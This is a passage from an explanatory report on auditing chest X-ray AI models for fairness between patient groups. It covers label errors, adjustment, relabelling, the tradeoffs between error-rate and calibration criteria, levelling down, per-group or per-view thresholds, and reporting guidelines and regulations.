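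For "no finding", the racial gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to about 1 in MIMIC-CXR. At a fixed threshold, changing the share of ill patients cannot by itself change the FNR, but changing their ages or diseases can. In the original MIMIC-CXR test set, for instance, 17% of images from Black patients and 27% from White patients showed a pleural effusion. Differences in age and type of disease therefore probably explain most of the "no finding" gap in these networks.

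The gap for pleural effusion remained at 5 to 6 points after rebalancing, so the mix of patients does not explain it. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the networks are worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, since AUROC after rebalancing was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, AUROC was still slightly higher for Black patients, so the threshold remains the more likely cause there.

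Glocker and colleagues point out that rebalancing cannot correct wrong labels. It can even create a new imbalance. In Table 11, 20% of the group is ill, but only 16% is recorded as ill. If researchers resampled this group until 20% had recorded disease, about 24% of the sample would actually be ill.

### When adjustment clarifies a gap and when it hides a harm

Suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients under 40 and 10% of older ones, whatever their race. Half of the ill Black patients are under 40, but only a fifth of the ill White patients are. The FNR is then 20% for Black patients and 14% for White patients, even though there is no gap between Black and White patients in the same age group.

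Both results are correct. The adjusted result shows that the model performs poorly on young patients' X-rays and that a separate threshold for each race would be the wrong remedy. But the model still misses six more of every 100 ill Black patients than of every 100 ill White patients, and a report that gave only the adjusted figure would hide this harm.

Adjustment is most useful when it leads to a remedy. *RadDiff* (2026) presents software that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. In a comparison of images from patients of different races, it mainly found differences in procedure and context, not anatomy. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view (the direction from which the image was taken). A hospital could set these thresholds without using the patient's race.

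But the way a hospital takes X-rays can also be part of the harm. Suppose its staff use a portable machine more often for one group, and the model misses more disease on portable images. Comparing the groups within each type of image might show no gap, even though that group's patients would still be worse off because of how the hospital X-rays them.

Adjusting for the size of an abnormality raises a similar problem. If one group's tumours are smaller on X-rays, comparing tumours of the same size shows whether the model reads them equally well in each group, but not how many patients in each group have a tumour that the model misses. The unadjusted gap measures the overall difference in missed tumours, so a report should give it alongside any adjusted gap and list the factors adjusted for.

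### Relabelling the images

The most direct check is to have radiologists reread a sample of the test images. For Rafferty and Rajan, two radiologists stated whether they agreed with the public labels for a subset of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images, and they often disagreed. For a fairness audit, it would be better to hide the existing label, the model's call and the patient's race from the radiologists, since any of these could influence them.

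The sample should include patients with and without recorded disease, and both positive and negative calls, in every group. Checking only patients with recorded disease would never reveal a hidden case. In Table 11, the model that finds no hidden cases gives negative calls to 3,800 patients recorded as healthy, 200 of whom are ill. Suppose radiologists reread 200 randomly chosen images from these 3,800 and find disease in 11. If the other labels are correct, this implies about 209 hidden cases and an FNR of 41%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 48%. Rereading 200 images would therefore be enough to show that the measured FNR of 25% is too low.

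### Using CT scans and later outcomes

Radiologists cannot label a disease that is not visible on the X-ray. A CT scan shows more, but doctors order one for only some patients. Suppose the model finds 80 of 100 ill patients, and doctors then scan 90% of the patients it flags and 10% of the others. The scans confirm 72 of the cases it found and 2 of those it missed, so the FNR is 2/74, or 3%, among the scanned patients with the disease, compared with 20% among all 100.

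Researchers can correct for this by dividing each count by the share of patients with that call who were scanned. This gives 72/0.9 = 80 found and 2/0.1 = 20 missed, for the correct FNR of 20%. The correction assumes that scanned patients resemble unscanned patients with the same call, which is doubtful if doctors choose the sicker ones. It also multiplies the chance error in the count of missed cases by ten. Scanning a random sample of patients with negative calls would make them representative, but it would expose many healthy people to radiation.

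Later medical records avoid that exposure. A new diagnosis of lung cancer within a year, for example, suggests that an earlier X-ray may have shown a tumour. But patients who have trouble getting care may be diagnosed later or never, so the records can miss disease in the same groups as before. An acute condition in the later records, such as pneumothorax, may also have developed after the X-ray.

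Zhang and colleagues tried death in hospital and length of stay as substitutes for the "no finding" label. If one group's patients die more often than another's at the same score, the score may understate how ill they are. Calibration against the original labels did not differ significantly between groups. However, patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died more often than other patients with the same score, and there were also some differences by age in deaths at the same score. This could be a sign of label bias, but age, other illnesses and the quality of care also affect survival.

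An audit of existing X-rays leaves out patients whose disease the hospital missed because it never X-rayed them. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients in emergency departments are less likely than White patients to get diagnostic imaging, even after adjustment for other factors.

### Testing how much label error would change the result

If relabelling is impossible, researchers can calculate how many hidden cases it would take to change their conclusion. Suppose the measured FNR is 25% in group A, with 600 cases found and 200 missed, and 30% in group B, where the labels are accurate. Group A appears better off. If A also has H hidden cases and the model misses all of them, the FNRs are equal when

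(200 + H)/(800 + H) = 0.30,

which gives an H of about 57. More hidden cases than this would reverse the ranking. If 3,800 patients in A have both a negative call and no recorded disease, only 1.5% of them would need to be ill. Given how often "no finding" labels are wrong in MIMIC-CXR, such a small gap would be weak evidence that A is really better off.

Fogliato and colleagues did a similar check for calibration. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of calibration by race, but it would have failed with just 20 unrecorded reoffenders among the white defendants who scored 8 out of 10. When they required the unrecorded reoffenders to be spread more evenly across the scores, 30 were needed to make it fail.

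Across 14 datasets from fields such as lending and criminal justice, Fawkes and colleagues found that label errors generally made comparisons of predictive values less reliable than comparisons of FNR or FPR. These are worst-case results, so typical errors may affect the comparisons less. Extra assumptions, such as that label errors are unrelated to the image, narrow the range of possible results. Fawkes and colleagues recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on those added later.

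## What patients, clinicians, hospitals and regulators lose under each criterion

Even with accurate labels, a hospital has to decide which measure to prioritize when it compares groups. The best choice depends mainly on what happens to patients after the model produces its result, so it differs between the four uses of chest X-ray software.

### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

When software clears X-rays on its own, nobody catches its misses at the time, so the FNR in each group matters most. Groups with similar false omission rates can have very different FNRs. For example, software might clear half of the healthy patients in each of two groups of 1,000, along with 2 of the 20 ill patients in the first group and 2 of the 200 in the second. The false omission rate is 0.4% in the first group and 0.5% in the second, so the first group looks slightly better off. But its FNR is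 10%, compared with 1% in the second group.

The false omission rate is still useful to a family doctor who receives a normal report for a patient who keeps coughing, because it shows how often such reports are wrong.

False alarms do less harm here than in other uses, because a radiologist reads every X-ray that the software doesn't clear. Healthy patients in a group with a high FPR mainly wait longer for their results, and the hospital saves less of its radiologists' time. PPV would be the worst main measure to report, because it leaves out everyone the software cleared.

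### Ordering the worklist

If the software only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, a miss makes an ill patient wait longer. The hospital should compare groups' FNRs for urgent findings and, better still, how long ill patients in each group wait for a report.

A group's AUROC measures how well the scores rank ill patients above healthy ones within that group, but patients from all groups wait in the same queue. In Table 7, groups A and B both have an AUROC of 0.86, but every score in B is 0.5 lower. If radiologists read the X-rays in order of score, an ill patient from A comes before a healthy patient from B 92% of the time, but an ill patient from B comes before a healthy patient from A only 76% of the time.

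False alarms also delay ill patients, because a healthy patient who moves up the queue pushes others back. Lowering the threshold for one group can therefore lengthen the wait for ill patients whom the software missed in another group.

### Supporting a radiologist as a second reader

A radiologist who sees an alert wants to know how likely the alert is to be correct, which is its positive predictive value (PPV). In a group with little disease, most alerts may be false even if the model's error rates are the same as in other groups. Radiologists may then dismiss alerts for that group, including the correct ones. If they trust the alerts too much, healthy patients get needless CT scans and the hospital pays for them.

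Neither the software's PPV nor its FNR measures how many ill patients both the radiologist and the software miss. Suppose that in each of two groups, the radiologist alone would miss 20 of 100 ill patients, and so would the software. In one group they miss 4 of the same patients, and in the other they miss 16 of the same patients. If the radiologist accepts every correct alert, the final FNR is 4% in the first group and 16% in the second, although the software's own FNR is 20% in both. A hospital whose radiologists will use the software therefore needs a study of radiologists working with it.

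### Giving a probability

Calibration within groups fits this use best, because the radiologist acts on the score itself. It also helps the hospital to plan, because calibrated scores add up to the expected number of ill patients.

Forcing error rates to be equal can leave a model badly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues note that training a model to satisfy equalised odds typically changes the effective threshold for one or more groups, so its decisions are unlikely to match clinical guidelines. Healthy patients in one group may then get needless CT scans, and ill patients in another may miss scans they need.

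Ill patients lose the most when a hospital reports only calibration, because calibration would not reveal a high FNR like group B's in Table 2.

### Finding one figure for regulators

A regulator would like to compare products that different companies tested at different hospitals. Predictive values are a poor basis for this comparison because they change with the base rate. The FNR does not change with the base rate alone, but a company can reduce it by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

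One solution is to compare products at the same FPR, for example by using sensitivity at a fixed specificity, which Zhang and colleagues include. This makes products easier to compare, but the threshold may be one that no hospital uses. AUROC has a similar drawback.

A limit on the gap between groups would not be enough, because a model that performs badly for everyone can meet it. For this reason, *FairLLaVA* also uses a combined measure of performance and fairness. A combined score would suit ranking products, but it doesn't show whether a low score comes from poor overall performance or a large gap.

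According to Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*, the radiology researcher Paul Yi and colleagues do not think there will ever be a universal fairness measure, and they want companies to disclose their thresholds. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) describes an assessment as complete only if it gives net benefit as well as each group's sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values at clinically chosen thresholds.

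Table 13. What people can lose when one criterion is the headline

| Criterion | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Radiologists | Hospitals | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal FNR | Little, if the FNR is also low | One group may get many more false alarms | A positive call can mean different risks | Follow-up may cost much more | A model that misses everyone passes |
| Equalised odds | The model may miss more disease in the better-served group | Some groups may get more false alarms | Scores may lose their meaning | Some calls may have to be random | A model that guesses passes |
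| Equal PPV | The measure leaves out missed patients | One group may still get more false alarms | Negative calls can mean different risks | A model that flags only obvious cases looks efficient | The figure changes with the base rate |
| Equal false omission rate | A high FNR can go unnoticed where disease is rare | The measure leaves out false alarms | Positive calls can mean different risks | Groups with more disease may need much more follow-up | The figure changes with the base rate |
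| Calibration within groups | The FNR can be much higher in one group | Little, if the threshold is sensible | Little, if the score is also informative | Little, if the score is also informative | A model that gives everyone their group's base rate passes |
| Equal AUROC | A threshold that is too high for one group goes unnoticed | A threshold that is too low for one group goes unnoticed | The measure does not show what a score means | The measure does not show the follow-up workload | A gap at the threshold stays hidden |

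### When a criterion becomes a target

Reporting a gap doesn't change anyone's care, but closing it can have serious drawbacks. Table 14 compares three ways to equalise the FNRs in Table 2, starting from the common threshold of 0.30.

Table 14. Three ways to equalise the FNR in Table 2

| | FNR in A | FNR in B | Patients flagged | Ill patients missed | False alarms | PPV in A | PPV in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
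| No change | 17.5% | 45% | 4,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 55% | 55% |
| Flag more patients in B | 17.5% | 17.5% | 9,500 | 525 | 7,025 | 55% | 12.7% |
| Flag fewer patients in A | 45% | 45% | 2,375 | 1,350 | 725 | 80% | 55% |
| Keep the total at 4,000 | 38% | 38% | 4,000 | 1,144 | 2,144 | 76% | 26% |

To bring B's FNR down to 17.5%, the hospital has to flag 5,500 more of B's patients. This finds 275 more ill patients but causes 5,225 more false alarms. B's FPR rises from 5% to 63%, compared with 17% in A. The hospital also has to choose these patients at random, because all 9,000 unflagged patients in B have the same score of 0.05.

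The hospital could instead raise A's FNR to 45%. It would then miss 550 more ill patients in A and help nobody in B. Healthy patients in A would have 1,075 fewer false alarms. But a threshold of 0.30 implies that avoiding seven false alarms is worth as much as finding three ill patients. At that rate, avoiding 1,075 false alarms is worth finding 461 ill patients, fewer than the additional 550 missed.

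A hospital with a fixed budget may be able to follow up only 4,000 patients. To equalise the FNRs, it would have to take 1,375 places from patients in A with a 30% risk and give them to patients in B with a 5% risk. It would then miss about 413 more ill patients in A and about 69 fewer in B.

Other criteria can do similar damage when used as targets. In Table 1, the false omission rate is 5.9% in A and 2.4% in B. The hospital could make the two rates equal by no longer flagging 667 of the patients it now flags in B. Half of them are ill, so B's FNR would rise from 20% to 53%.

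### Whether closing gaps in chest X-ray models has harmed patients

Zhang and colleagues found that methods for closing gaps between groups can make a model worse for every group. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, using three methods that penalise a network when its scores differ between groups of ill patients or between groups of healthy patients. With a large enough penalty, the networks satisfied equalised odds, but AUROC fell and calibration worsened in every group. No group did better overall at any level of the penalty. A likely reason is that the penalty gives the network no new information about disease, and one way to make scores more alike is to make them less informative.

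*OxEnsemble* (2025) warns that such "levelling down" can have fatal consequences for patients and may not meet legal standards of fairness.

Zhang and colleagues also considered minimax fairness, which judges a model by its error in the worst-off group. By this standard, flagging fewer patients in A is no improvement, because the highest FNR in Table 14 stays at 45%. The measure of error has to include false alarms, because otherwise the best model would be one that flags everyone. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods designed to help the worst-off group, but none did better than balancing the training data by repeating images from smaller groups until all groups had equal numbers.

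They conclude that not every gap needs correcting, because a disease can be harder to recognise in some groups, such as older patients with several illnesses. They recommend choosing a model that cannot be improved for one group without making it worse for another.

Mottez, Fay and colleagues reported better results from a newer test in *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025). They replaced only the final layer of a DenseNet-121 with XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees, and added training images about which the model was uncertain. This narrowed the gaps by sex, age and race on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR without reducing overall performance.

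Mottez and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. This area depends on the base rate, so it can differ between groups even when the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in each. For example, an enlarged heart is recorded in 18.3% of their CheXpert images from Black patients and 11.5% of those from White patients. The gaps they measured may therefore partly reflect how common each disease is in each group.

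They also give FNRs for pleural effusion in women, which do not have this problem. Table 15 shows them before and after the change.

Table 15. FNR for pleural effusion in women

| | White | Asian | Black | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

White and Black women benefited, while Asian women did slightly worse. The gap in false alarms also fell, from 1.5 to 0.7 points, so the improvement does not seem to come from moving errors from one group to another. But the changes are small and the table has no confidence intervals. The FNRs are also puzzling, because Mottez and colleagues chose thresholds meant to find more than 95% of effusions, but an FNR of 14% means finding only 86%.

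Measures of spread can fail to detect levelling down. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on the NIH images. The spread of AUROC across patient groups did not differ significantly between strategies (p = 0.32), but AUROC in the worst-off group did (p = 5 × 10⁻²⁷). A hospital that looked only at the spread would have had no reason to avoid the strategy with the lowest AUROC in the worst-off group.

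*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* suggests setting a limit in advance on how much performance may fall and applying it to each group separately. If FNR may rise by at most one percentage point in any group, the change in Table 15 would pass, ignoring sampling error. Flagging fewer patients in group A would fail, because it would raise that group's FNR by 27.5 points.

### Setting a threshold for each group

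A hospital can also change error rates without retraining the model by giving each group its own threshold. This can easily equalise the rate of missed disease, but it produces a gap in false alarms like the one in Table 14.

Equalising both error rates is harder, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out. Two groups can have the same FNR and FPR only where their ROC curves meet. If the curves do not meet at a suitable point, the hospital has to decide some cases at random in the group for which the model works better, which means treating that group worse on purpose.

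Thresholds are also less reliable for small groups. If a hospital has only 20 X-rays from patients in one group who have the disease, a threshold that detects 80% of those cases might detect anywhere from about 60% to 95% of new ones.

These objections do not rule out group thresholds in every situation, because whether a separate threshold treats patients more or less equally depends on calibration. In Table 6, B's scores are half the true risks, so if the hospital lowers B's threshold from 0.15 to 0.075, it follows up patients above the same true risk in both groups. It then misses 12 ill patients in B instead of 72. Recalibrating the scores would have the same effect. In Table 2, the scores are already calibrated, so with a lower threshold for B, the hospital would follow up B's patients at a lower risk than A's.

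Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals examine each group's threshold before retraining a model. They also call for research on whether separate thresholds can remove the gaps without harming any group.

#### Thresholds by X-ray view

Hospitals can avoid using race by setting a threshold for each X-ray view instead, as Lotter did. An invented example shows how this can narrow a racial gap. At a common threshold, a model misses 30% of disease on X-rays taken from the front, which is usual for patients in bed, and 10% on those taken from behind. Of the ill patients, 60% of Black patients and 30% of White patients have X-rays taken from the front. The FNR is therefore 22% for Black patients and 16% for White patients. If the hospital lowers the threshold for X-rays taken from the front until the model misses 10% on those too, the FNR is 10% for both groups. The lower threshold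 also causes more false alarms on these X-rays, and in this example Black patients would probably get a larger share of them.

Separate thresholds for each view can remove only the part of a gap that comes from differences in view. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within each hospital, the gap in FPR was significant for 114 of their 117 classifiers. When they compared patients with the same view at the same hospital, it was still significant for 102. These thresholds may therefore narrow a racial gap, but they probably would not close it in most of these classifiers.

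### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

The main reporting guideline for medical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out as a checklist of 27 items. Several of these concern fairness:

- Researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients.
- They should name every performance measure they used and explain why they chose it. The checklist gives discrimination (usually AUROC), calibration and clinical utility as examples.
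- They should describe anything they did to make the model fairer, and any recalibration for particular groups.
- They should state whether the method of diagnosis was consistent across groups.

Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI covers how to report a study, not how to develop or evaluate a model. It doesn't specify a fairness criterion. A study could apparently satisfy the item on patient groups by reporting only each group's AUROC, which would not show how many ill patients the model misses. The item on how researchers chose a threshold applies only to studies that develop a model, so it does not cover an outside audit of an existing one.

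Researchers do not always follow the guideline either. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviewed nine studies of software that reads breast cancer pathology reports. Only one fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not report one. These studies concern a different use of AI, so they do not show how often chest X-ray studies omit this information.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations on the data behind medical AI, developed with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. The recommendations encourage developers to test how their choices affect performance across groups, particularly those with worse health outcomes. Developers who cannot meet a recommendation should explain why and say that not meeting it could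 contribute to harm. The recommendations are voluntary, though regulators and funders may choose to make them compulsory. Their definition of "fairness methods" covers comparing groups on any performance measure, without favouring one.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want regulators to check medical software, especially triage software, for underdiagnosis before approving it. They also call for research on the advantages and disadvantages of each fairness measure in particular uses, so that policymakers can standardise the checks.

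Official rules and guidance from 2024 and 2025 address differences between groups but do not specify a fairness criterion. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and, where appropriate, to describe the system's performance for specific groups. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance by patient group.

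In the US, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination through decision tools in federally funded healthcare. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A chest X-ray tool would probably fall under this requirement if its threshold depended on race. A threshold that depended on X-ray view would not trigger the requirement by itself, but the ban on discrimination would still apply.
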